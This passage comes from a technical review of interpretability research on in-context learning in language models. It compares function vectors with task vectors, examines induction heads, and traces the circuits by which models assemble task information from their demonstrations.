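| Antonym | 0.0–2.7% | 46.0–67.7% |
| Capitalize | 3.7–12.5% | 76.1–97.8% |
| Country to capital | 3.9–23.2% | 56.7–72.4% |
| English to French | 0.0–0.3% | 19.0–51.2% |
| Present to past tense | 0.0–0.7% | 16.1–67.2% |
| Singular to plural | 0.0–0.3% | 36.0–82.9% |

One of the sentences, "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", contradicts the antonym task. With the vector, GPT-J still completed it with an antonym 52.7% of the time, such as "correct" for "erroneous". The vector can therefore override an explicit cue in the prompt, much as a task vector can override contrary demonstrations.

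However, the scoring was more generous than in the main experiment. An answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, or the first ten for capitals. The researchers also added the vector at every generated token instead of only once. This may explain why the past-tense vector scored so much higher in most of the sentences than the 19.7% it got on bare queries. Still, the results show that the vector's effect doesn't require a prompt that looks like a list of examples.

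### Other ways to choose the heads

Ranking by average indirect effect selects heads that raise the probability of the correct answer. It excludes heads that respond to the task but lower that probability, because their scores are negative. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for both kinds in three small Pythia models (410 million to 1.4 billion parameters). The prompts showed pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is greater than 7".

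Wang first screened for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the demonstrated labels, then tested each candidate on pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Across three models and two families of rules, Wang found 54 cases in which a head supported the correct label and 27 in which a head opposed it.

Setting the outputs of the opposing heads to zero improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one combination, removing the supporting heads and removing the opposing heads had opposite effects of similar size. Removing both groups left the average preference for the correct label almost unchanged, so an experimenter who tested only the combined group might have concluded that these heads didn't matter.

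These models performed poorly on the tasks, which limits how far the finding extends. In that same combination, Pythia-410M chose the right label only 54.6% of the time before the intervention, so the opposing heads may reflect a model that has barely learned the task. The heads' roles also changed with the task, which matters more for function vectors. One group of heads opposed the correct label on a digit rule but supported the correct answer on antonyms. A head like that could have large effects on individual tasks but an average effect near zero, and the method of Todd and colleagues would then miss it.

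Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) also select heads without patching in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They use each head's average behaviour in ordinary text to estimate what it would typically output at the final colon of a prompt. They subtract this estimate from the head's average output on task prompts and choose the heads with the largest difference. The function vector is the sum of the differences. On six tasks in GPT-J and Gemma-2-2B, they report accuracy comparable to selection by patching, with only one run of the model per prompt.

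This agreement supports the general finding that a few heads are enough, but it makes any particular set of ten harder to interpret. Adler and colleagues' method has no shuffled-label comparison, so a head can rank high because it responds to the format or the type of answer. If heads chosen without that comparison transfer about as well as heads chosen with it, zero-shot accuracy cannot show that the chosen heads carry the rule itself.

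### The two methods of 2023 compared

Task vectors and function vectors often appear together as one discovery. They differ at almost every step:

| | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Entire state of the last token at one layer | Outputs of selected heads from several layers |
| Source | One prompt with a dummy query | Average over 100 prompts |
| Insertion | Replaces the existing state | Adds to the existing state |
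| Layer | Best layer on a development set | About a third of the way through |
| Queries counted | All | Those answered correctly with ten demonstrations |

Replacing the state erases whatever the model had computed at that token, including any tendency toward a different answer. Adding a function vector preserves that computation, so the vector has to change the output while the original computation continues. Replacement also has the advantage of using a state the model actually produced, though on a different prompt. The sum of an existing state and an average from a hundred other prompts may be unlike any state the model normally produces.

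Because a function vector averages over many sets of demonstrations, it is unlikely to preserve any one of them, whereas a task vector could be a compressed record of the single set it came from. A function vector could still contain a blend of typical inputs and outputs, so averaging doesn't rule out every explanation based on similarity.

Selected heads can also be used without averaging. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds the heads in the same way but sums their outputs on a single prompt, to study how that prompt's demonstrations form the vector. The resulting vector again depends on one set of examples.

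The accuracies in the two original papers do not establish which method is better. GPT-J is the only model the papers share, and even there the better method depends on the task. For past tenses, Hendel and colleagues report 76% with the task vector, while the other paper reports 19.7% with the function vector. For capital cities, the task vector reached 72% and the function vector 83.2%.

Part of the difference comes from which queries are scored. In the experiment by Hendel and colleagues, GPT-J named 80% of capitals correctly with demonstrations and 72% with the task vector. If it also named all of that 72% correctly with demonstrations, scoring only the queries it got right with demonstrations would raise the task vector's score to 90%, above the function vector's.

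The prompts and word lists differ as well. Hendel and colleagues used adjectives in prompts with arrows, and GPT-J gave the right antonym 43% of the time without demonstrations or a vector. Todd and colleagues used adjectives, nouns and verbs in a question-and-answer format. Their zero-shot baseline averaged 5.5% over six tasks, so it was at most 33% on any one task. The two antonym tasks therefore differed in difficulty even without a vector. A fair comparison would need the same model, prompts and queries, with the best layer for each method.

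### Models tested since

Later researchers have identified function-vector heads in models smaller and newer than the original five. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) covers GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Pythia models ranging from 70 million parameters, with 48 attention heads, to 6.9 billion. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) closely repeats the extraction on Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using 20 heads in each.

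*AlgoTrace* (2025) applies the method to newer models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Phi-4, and Phi-4-Reasoning. It uses 20 to 45 heads, depending on the model. Xiong and colleagues include function vectors among their baselines for the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on which they tested task vectors. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the method to models that process both images and language.

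Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, is still the largest model in this group. Searches of research preprints up to October 2026 found no extraction of function vectors from a 2026 frontier model. This may be partly because the method requires the output of every attention head, which outside researchers can access only in models with public weights.

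## Does the vector hold a rule or a list of likely answers?

A "capital city" vector might work without encoding any rule. It might only make city names more likely, and the model's existing association between each country and its capital would then determine which city it outputs. Suppose that after "France →" a model gives "France" a score of 5, "Paris" 4 and "London" 1, and outputs the highest-scoring word, "France". If a vector adds 3 to the score of every city, "Paris" rises to 7 and "London" to 4, so the model outputs "Paris". The same vector would produce "Rome" after "Italy →" if the scores there followed the same pattern.

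Not every vector can be explained as a list of likely answers. Making letters more likely, for example, wouldn't make a model choose the last letter of a list over the first. But many of the tasks from 2023 have answers of one recognizable type, such as capitals, plurals or past tenses, and for those tasks this explanation is a serious possibility.

### Reading a vector as a list of words

To predict the next token, a language model scores every token $w$ in its vocabulary by taking the dot product $u_w \cdot h$ of its final state $h$ and a stored direction $u_w$ for that token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers can apply the same calculation to a vector from a middle layer to get a ranked list of the tokens that the vector would promote if it reached the output unchanged. Later layers may well change it, so an unreadable list doesn't mean that the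 vector carries no information.

Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors for four tasks in three models. In LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens for the "previous letter" task include "alphabet" and "preceding". For French-to-English translation, "English" is in the top ten and "translate" is in the top twenty. None of these words appeared in the prompts. They take this as evidence that the vector carries information about the task's meaning.

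The evidence is inconsistent, however. The French-to-English list also contains "Mason", "immer" and "Santi", which have no obvious connection to translation, and neither "English" nor "translate" appears in the lists for the other two models. GPT-J's list begins with "other", "name", "the" and "true", and Pythia 12B's consists mostly of short common words and single letters. Yet the vectors work in those models too. Pythia 12B translates 68% of the French words correctly with the vector and 14% without it.

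Some task vectors decode to possible answers rather than descriptions of the task. GPT-J's vector for gerunds decodes to "getting", "storing" and "working", and its vector for capitals decodes mainly to names of large cities. This is what we would expect if the vectors held lists of likely answers instead of rules.

Todd and colleagues decoded GPT-J's function vectors in the same way:

| Task | Most probable tokens |
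|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Capitalize | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| English to French | "masc", "embr", "è" and unreadable symbols |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |

Four of the six lists contain possible answers. Most words in the antonym list instead evoke opposition or reversal in general, and the French list is nonsense.

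A readable list of answers is also a poor predictor of whether the vector works. The function vector for judging sentiment decodes to "positive" and "negative", and the one for matching athletes to sports decodes to "basketball", "football" and "soccer", but adding either vector barely improves GPT-J's accuracy. The French vector decodes to nonsense, but adding it raises accuracy to 44.7%.

### Rebuilding a vector from its words

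Todd and colleagues tested the deflationary reading by building new vectors from the decoded words alone. Let $D(v)$ be the probability distribution over tokens that a vector $v$ decodes to. They took the distribution for the function vector $v_t$, kept only its $k$ most probable tokens, and called the result $Q_{tk}$. They then searched for a vector that decodes to the same distribution:

$$\hat v_{tk} = \arg\min_v \; \text{CE}(Q_{tk}, D(v))$$

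CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the two distributions agree. If a function vector works only by promoting its decoded words, the rebuilt vector should work about as well. Todd and colleagues tried this with the top 100 tokens and with GPT-J's full vocabulary of about 50,000:

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt, top 100 tokens | Rebuilt, full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
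| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

When rebuilt to match only their 100 most probable tokens, the vectors for antonyms, capitalizing and translating into French lose almost all their effect. For comparison, GPT-J averages 5.5% accuracy on the six tasks with no vector. The rebuilt vectors reproduce the top 100 probabilities almost perfectly, so a poor match does not explain the loss. These three function vectors therefore do not work by promoting their 100 most probable tokens.

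The evidence that the vector holds a list of likely answers is much stronger for capitals, where the rebuilt vector keeps about 70% of the original's accuracy, than for plurals, where it keeps about half. The past-tense result is weaker evidence because the original vector was already weak on that task.

But a hundred tokens cover some answer sets much better than others. The capitals dataset has only 197 countries, so a hundred tokens could cover a good part of the answers. The antonym dataset has 2,398 word pairs and the French one 4,705. A vector that slightly raised the probability of thousands of adjectives would fail the 100-token test, even though it held only a long list of likely answers.

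Using the full vocabulary meets this objection, and performance then recovers to 39.6% on antonyms and 42.0% on French. But a vector in GPT-J has only 4,096 numbers and must match about 50,000 token scores, so only a vector very close to the original, apart from its length, could reproduce them all. The search may have found most of the original vector again, along with whatever else that vector contains, so the recovery doesn't show that word probabilities are enough.

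Oddly, accuracy on capitals falls from 58.1% to 29.0% when the match includes more words, though both figures vary widely between runs, by 18.5 and 15.1 percentage points. Cross-entropy gives little weight to improbable tokens, so a rebuilt vector can match almost perfectly and still be wrong about thousands of them. GPT-J also rescales its final state before scoring the words, so a rebuilt vector can match the words and still have the wrong magnitude.

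### Boosts that depend on the query

A more direct test is to add the vector and see which tokens become more likely. Todd and colleagues measured the change in each token's log probability for a few queries in GPT-J. The table compares the tokens that rose most with the tokens that the vector itself decodes to. Some tokens are only the beginnings of words, such as "Pret" for "Pretoria".

| Vector and query | Largest rises | Rises for the vector's decoded tokens |
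|---|---|---|
| Capital, "South Africa" | Pret 4.7, Johannes 4.2, Dur 4.0 | London 1.3, Moscow 1.1, Paris 1.0 |
| Capital, "Syria" | Damascus 4.9, Tart 4.2, Raqqa 4.1 | London 2.2, Moscow 2.1, Paris 2.1 |
| Antonym, "static" | evolving 4.0, flexible 3.8, polymorph 3.7 | counterpart 0.4, destroy 0.2, lesser −0.3 |
| French, "advertisement" | ann 7.6, aff 6.8, annon 6.7 | masc 1.3, embr −0.5 |

In natural logarithms, a rise of 4.7 multiplies a probability by about 110 and a rise of 1.3 by less than 4. Cities in the country that the query named had the largest rises. If the capital vector gave every city the same boost, as in the example with "Paris" and "London", their log probabilities would all rise by the same amount, so something in the later layers combines the vector with the query.

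This still doesn't show that the vector holds a rule about capitals. Johannesburg, Durban, Raqqa and Aleppo aren't capitals, but the vector raised them almost as much as Pretoria and Damascus. It may convey something closer to "name a city in this country", and the model's own associations may then put the capital first. These few examples may also not be typical.

Tasks that share all their answers provide better evidence. Todd and colleagues extracted one function vector for naming the next item in a sequence and another for naming the previous item, using days, months, letters and numbers. Given "Sunday" and no vector, GPT-J repeated "Sunday". It answered "Monday" with the next-item vector and "Saturday" with the previous-item vector. Given "z", it answered "a" with the next-item vector and "y" with the previous-item vector. Both vectors clearly improved accuracy over the zero-shot baseline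 in GPT-J and in all three sizes of Llama 2.

No fixed list of boosts can do both jobs perfectly, however long the list. Take the seven days of the week. Let $b_q(w)$ be the model's score for the day $w$ when the query is the day $q$ and there is no vector, and let $r(w)$ be the fixed boost that a vector gives to $w$. To get the next day right, the boosted score of the following day, $q{+}1$, must exceed that of the preceding day, $q{-}1$. Adding up this condition over all seven queries gives

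$$\sum_q b_q(q{+}1) + \sum_q r(q{+}1) \;>\; \sum_q b_q(q{-}1) + \sum_q r(q{-}1)$$

Each sum includes the boost for each of the seven days once, so the two sums are equal and cancel. The model must therefore score following days higher in total than preceding days even without the boosts. The previous-day task requires the opposite, by the same reasoning. Both can't be true of one model given the same bare queries, whatever the boosts are.

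The argument applies only if both vectors succeed on every day of the week. But the published examples include two days, and the reported accuracies combine days with other sequences. Even so, a list of answers seems unlikely to produce clear gains in both directions.

### A fixed offset between words

The vector might do more than list likely answers and act on the query, but in a very simple way. Language models represent words as vectors called embeddings, and the difference between two embeddings can correspond to a relation. If "Paris" minus "France" is about the same vector as "Rome" minus "Italy", adding that offset to the embedding of any country should lead to its capital. Mikolov and colleagues described this arithmetic in 2013 for word2vec, a method of learning word embeddings. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector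 Arithmetic* that language models use it too. A function vector might just be an offset of this kind.

Todd and colleagues object that an offset can't produce antonyms. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the embeddings of "big" and "small", and let $v$ be the antonym offset. Since each word is the antonym of the other,

$$w + v = w' \quad \text{and} \quad w' + v = w$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $2v = 0$, so the offset would have to be zero, and "big" and "small" would have the same embedding. GPT-J's antonym function vector works on both members of such pairs, so Todd and colleagues conclude that it must do something other than add an offset.

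The proof assumes that the addition lands exactly on the antonym, but in practice landing nearby could be enough. If "big" and "small" were each other's nearest neighbours, a model that chose the nearest word other than the query would need no offset. A single offset is harder to defend for days of the week. The seven steps from one day to the next lead back to the start, so at least one of them must point sideways or backwards relative to the offset.

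The two kinds of vector also work at different depths. According to Todd and colleagues, the offsets that Merullo and colleagues studied are most effective in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones. Function vectors show the reverse. The two may be different mechanisms, and a model could use offsets for some relations and something more elaborate for others.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

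Even if function vectors aren't offsets between words, they may support a similar arithmetic between tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy returns "Italy", First-Capital returns "Rome", and Last-Copy returns "France". They combined the three function vectors to obtain one for a fourth task, which should return "Paris":

$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

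Suppose each vector is the sum of two parts, where one specifies which item to select and the other what to do with it. First-Copy is then $F + C$, First-Capital is $F + K$, and Last-Copy is $L + C$. Adding Last-Copy to First-Capital and subtracting First-Copy gives $(L + C) + (F + K) - (F + C) = L + K$, which means "take the last item and name its capital".

They did the same for eight tasks in GPT-J. They compared the combined vector with a function vector extracted directly from examples of the fourth task, and with an ordinary prompt of ten demonstrations. The scores include queries that the model gets wrong when given demonstrations.

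| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Direct vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalize first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Capitalize | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Present to past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
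| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On capitals, the combined vector nearly doubled the accuracy of the ordinary prompt. It also matched or beat the direct vector on every task except French. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may be separate processes in the model, and that a vector can trigger each one.

A list of likely answers doesn't easily explain the success on capitals, because it would favour "Paris" and "Rome" wherever "France" and "Italy" stood in the query. A model choosing at random among the capitals of five listed countries would be right 20% of the time, compared with 60% here. But part of the difference could come from a tendency to use the most recent country, which would help on any "last item" task.

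The successes also don't carry over reliably to other models. For capitals, the combined vector scored 0.37 in Llama 2 13B, far below the 0.86 of ordinary prompting, but in Llama 2 70B it scored 0.94, above ordinary prompting's 0.81. On French it failed in all three models. Llama 2 70B scored 0.84 with demonstrations, 0.13 with the direct vector and 0.17 with the combined one. The direct vector's low score suggests that the function vector's failure to capture the task at all is a bigger problem here than the addition.

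### Do later layers do more than translate the vector?

Todd and colleagues' last argument for a rule is that function vectors lose most of their effect in late layers. A vector that only boosted a list of answers or added an offset should still work there. They infer that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in the layers that follow, and that these computations perform the task.

This inference overlooks the possibility that an early vector is a list of boosts in a form that can't be used directly at the output. The later layers could convert it in a purely linear way, by multiplying it by the same matrix for every query. Adding the vector too late would then fail because too few layers remained to convert it.

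Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, present evidence for this kind of translation. They trained their vectors instead of extracting them from prompts with demonstrations. They added a vector $\theta$ to the last token's state in a zero-shot prompt, then adjusted it by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the query and $y$ the correct answer. For antonyms they used 240 word pairs for training and 160 to decide when to stop.

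The trained vectors performed far better than extracted ones. Averaged over seven datasets, a trained vector at the middle layer of Llama 3.1-8B reached 83.5%, compared with 37.8% for a task vector in the style of Hendel and colleagues and 37.3% for a function vector. An ordinary prompt with eight demonstrations scored slightly below 80%. Vectors trained for late layers were less accurate than those for early layers but still had a substantial effect, so late layers can use a suitable vector.

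To measure how the effect travels, Yang and colleagues used a dataset of film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". They looked for a single matrix $W$ that predicts how the vector changes the model's final state:

$$h'_{\text{final}} - h_{\text{final}} \approx W\theta$$

Here $h_{\text{final}}$ is the final state without the vector and $h'_{\text{final}}$ is the final state with it. One vector isn't enough to determine the matrix $W$, so they ran the model on many versions of $\theta$ with random noise added. They then used $W$ to compute a new vector from the two labels, $W^\top(u_{\text{positive}} + u_{\text{negative}})$, which should raise the scores of both labels if the effect is linear. When scaled to the same length as $\theta$ and inserted at the same layer, the new vector matched the trained vector's accuracy for most layers.

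Yang and colleagues next split $W$ into a rotation, which changes a vector's direction, and a stretch. Vectors trained for early layers decoded to irrelevant tokens, but after the rotation they decoded to words related to the task. The later the layer, the less rotation its vectors needed. GPT-J's later layers may likewise rotate the French function vector towards French words, which could explain how it can work although it decodes to nonsense.

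Attention heads could plausibly do the translation, because each head applies a fixed matrix to its input. Yang and colleagues applied every later head's matrix to $\theta$, added up the results and inserted the sum in place of $\theta$. This restored much of the gain in Llama 3.1-8B and four other models, but not in the remaining three.

If the linear account held for every task, the deflationary reading would be correct. The same matrix $W$ would apply to every query, so $\theta$ would always change the final state by $W\theta$. Apart from the final rescaling, this change would add a fixed amount, $u_w \cdot W\theta$, to the score of each word $w$. The vector would therefore be a list of score boosts, written in different coordinates.

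For film reviews, a list of labels to boost may be enough. The rebuilt vector favours both labels by design, so the choice between them must come from how the model processes the review. Yang and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a vector on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and applied it to the other six tasks. It scored 46.2% on RTE, which uses the same labels, and at most 1.3% on the rest. They attribute the transfer to the shared labels. RTE is also much the same task as SNLI, so a shared rule could have transferred too, but 46.2% is no better than guessing between two labels, so the vector seems to have transferred the labels without the ability to choose between them.

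The same account can't work for the next and previous day, because no fixed list of boosts could get both tasks right. The film reviews could not have revealed this limit because they had only two possible labels. The trained vectors also don't show what a model extracts from demonstrations, since training optimized them directly for the right answers and used no demonstrations. In Liu's experiments with planted pathways, interventions trained to succeed were the most likely to work through routes that a model doesn't normally use. A better test of the disagreement would fit one matrix $W$ to the extracted function vectors for both the next and the previous item. If the later layers only translate, that matrix should predict the model's answers in both directions, but the argument from the seven days implies that it cannot.

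## How does the model build the vector from the examples?

Of the attention heads that could carry information from the demonstrations to the last token, the best known is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Take the text "Vernon Quill arrived late, so Vernon", and suppose that each word is one token. Two heads in different layers can complete it with "Quill":

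1. At "Quill", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous position and copies information about "Vernon" into the state at "Quill".
2. At the second "Vernon", the induction head attends to the position that now contains "preceded by Vernon". That position is "Quill", so the head raises the probability of "Quill" as the next word.

This copying fails on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". "Corn" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. The arrow appears twice before the final one, followed by "Red" and then "Green", so an induction head at the final arrow would promote those two words. Like the plain similarity vote, copying can't produce "Yellow", which isn't in the prompt.

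*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words rather than individual tokens, and finds that they are responsible for word-level translation. Such a head might carry the meaning of an English query to the last position, where the model expresses it in French. Something else would still have to determine the output language.

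### Which heads does accuracy depend on?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made induction heads the leading explanation of in-context learning. In small models, in-context learning improved at the same point in training as induction heads formed, and removing the heads impaired it. But the paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which involves no demonstrations.

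In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. This lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%. On language tasks, the models then performed little better with demonstrations than without them.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. A head scored high if, at each token in the second copy, it attended to the token that came right after that same token in the first. They found function-vector heads with Todd and colleagues' method, using 26 tasks. For each type, they selected the 2% of heads with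 the highest scores.

Induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlap. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, and in most models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Removing induction heads can therefore also remove heads that partly carry the task.

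Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 other tasks while they disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over the whole set of tasks. They did this in two ways:

- When they simply removed the highest-scoring heads, losing function-vector heads hurt accuracy more. Losing induction heads still hurt more than losing random ones.
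- When they spared the top 2% of the other type, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

The gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types mattered about equally. The function-vector scores showed no clear trend with size, so larger models don't simply have stronger individual heads of this type.

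The ranking reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt think this choice of measure is the main reason earlier studies disagree with theirs. The correlation between the two scores could also explain the large losses Crosbie and Shutova found.

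The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they are selected for their effect on answers, whereas induction heads are selected for where they attend in random text. The test for induction heads also detects only literal matches, so it could miss a head that matches by meaning. The result is good evidence that copying what followed a literal match isn't the main mechanism for these tasks, but it doesn't rule out a more abstract kind of matching.

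Induction heads remain essential when the pattern consists of repeated tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

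Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

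They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the function-vector mechanism develops. Alternatively, they suggest, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The ablations count against this alternative, since function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal. But the first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Accuracy with demonstrations also began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads formed, so function-vector heads can't explain the early improvement.

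The ablations can't show that one type of head is necessary for the other to develop. As Barez and colleagues point out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) instead intervened during training, by omitting the loss on tokens that an induction circuit could predict. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads but could still learn tasks whose answers were absent from the prompt. This weakens the case that induction is a necessary precursor but doesn't refute it, because some induction heads still formed.

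### From the demonstrations to the last token

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced the routes by which Gemma-2 2B assembles information from its demonstrations. To cut the route from one position to another, they replaced the activations the second position received from the first with activations from a prompt of random words in the same format. They cut every route outside a chosen set and measured the remaining accuracy. This tests whether the chosen routes are sufficient for the task, which removing a few heads does not.

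They began with the simplest plausible set. Each demonstrated output reads its own input, and the last token reads all the demonstrated outputs and the query. Where this wasn't enough, they added routes between demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, the accuracies were:

| Task | Full model | No routes between demonstrations | Selected routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
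| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalize | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The selected routes keep at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on every task. For copying, they include no routes between demonstrations. For capital cities and capitalizing, routes between demonstrations account for most of the difference in accuracy. The same selected routes keep about 90% or more of the accuracy in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. But with shorter prompts of five demonstrations, they keep only 78% of the 2B model's accuracy on capitals and 81% on past tenses.

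To find out what each route carries, Bakalova and colleagues replaced its contents with activations from prompts that differed in one respect. For capital cities, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. In the lower layers, each country's position absorbs from the previous country the information that the inputs are countries. Which country came before makes no difference to the answer.
2. Each capital's position reads the country it belongs to. It also absorbs the type of output from the previous capital. In some tasks, this route between outputs carries information about the task as well.
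3. In the middle and upper layers, the last token collects the relation from the capitals' positions. Function-vector heads do much of this work.
4. The last token also reads the query, whose own state has absorbed the type of input from the last demonstration.

In the third step, activations from different but correct country–capital pairs worked just as well, but activations from wrong pairs, such as France with London, did not. Three of the other tasks gave the same result, so the last token collects information about the rule and not just the kinds of words. But when the task was matching athletes to their sports, wrong pairs preserved over 90% of the accuracy, so a list of people and sports was enough for that task.

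These findings are hard to reconcile with a vote weighted by similarity to the query. Bakalova and colleagues changed the query side of the comparison between the last token and the demonstrations, taking it from another prompt for the same task. Accuracy on capitals went from 0.80 to 0.81, and accuracy on the other tasks changed just as little. If the last token favoured the demonstrations most like the query, this change should have disrupted the answers.

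### When some demonstrations are ambiguous

The verb "put" has the same present and past tense, so "put → put" could be an example of either copying or the past tense. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts in which seven of the ten demonstrations were ambiguous in this way. The full model gave the right past tense 95% of the time. Without routes between demonstrations, accuracy was 56%, and most errors were copies of the query. A larger set of such routes raised accuracy to 90%.

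In the latent-variable calculation, "put → put" would barely change the odds between the two tasks because both predict it. One example such as "jump → jumped" would nearly rule out copying, and further ambiguous examples would not make it likely again. The circuit without routes between demonstrations doesn't behave this way. It seems closer to counting examples, with seven that look like copying weighed against three that don't.

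The missing routes could help by changing how the model represents either the ambiguous examples or the clear ones. To find out which, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the activations that the last token read from each group. Accuracy was still 0.90 when the activations for the ambiguous examples came from a prompt with no clear examples, but it fell to 0.46 when those for the clear examples came from a prompt with no ambiguous ones. The clear examples therefore seem to carry a stronger or different signal when the model has also seen ambiguous ones.

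*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, by some of the same researchers, finds that attention also shifts towards examples that are more informative in context. This is compatible with the earlier result that attention hardly mattered, because the replacement prompts in that experiment showed the same unambiguous task, so no example was much more informative than another.

### Classification as a lookup

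Text classification seems to work differently. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 and Falcon models on six sentence-classification datasets. They propose three steps:

1. The model encodes each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:".
2. The position of each demonstrated label combines that encoding with the label itself.
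3. The final colon attends to the labels whose texts resemble the query, and copies them.

The last two steps form an induction circuit that matches meanings rather than identical tokens. However, more than half of the heads that attended strongly to the labels didn't favour the correct one.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides more direct causal evidence for such a lookup in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Its prompts attach arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" to two classes of sentence. At each position, an attention head reads a key, which affects how much it attends there, and a value, which is the content it copies. When Gao and Gao exchanged the two labels throughout a prompt, the values at the label positions in Qwen3-4B's upper layers carried 86% of the effect on its answer. When they instead gave one label a sentence of the other class, the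 keys carried about 80%. Each label position thus stores its label under a key that reflects the class of its sentence.

The disagreement with Bakalova and colleagues may therefore come from the difference in tasks. Every country–capital pair shows the same rule, so no pair is much more useful than another for a given query. In a classification prompt, only the demonstrations from the query's class show the correct label.

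### What breaks when researchers cut a connection

Cho and colleagues tested their three steps by cutting the attention connections that each one needs. Llama 3 8B scored 68.55% with four demonstrations and 50.65% with none. Cutting a connection in every layer changed the first figure by the following number of percentage points:

| Connection cut | Change | Control: as many unrelated connections |
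|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the colon after it | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text to the final colon | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Colon to the demonstrated label | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Demonstrated labels to the final colon | −10.22 | −0.06 |

All four losses are well above the controls, so the model uses these connections. If the demonstrations worked only through this circuit, the last cut should have removed their benefit, but about 43% of it remained. Cho and colleagues describe three ways the model can bypass the circuit. Several copies of the circuit may run in parallel across different layers. The model can also answer directly from its encoding of the query, as it does without demonstrations. Finally, the colon in an earlier demonstration may already hold a predicted label, which the model can copy to later colons. Cutting the connections between colons caused a loss of 1.56 points.

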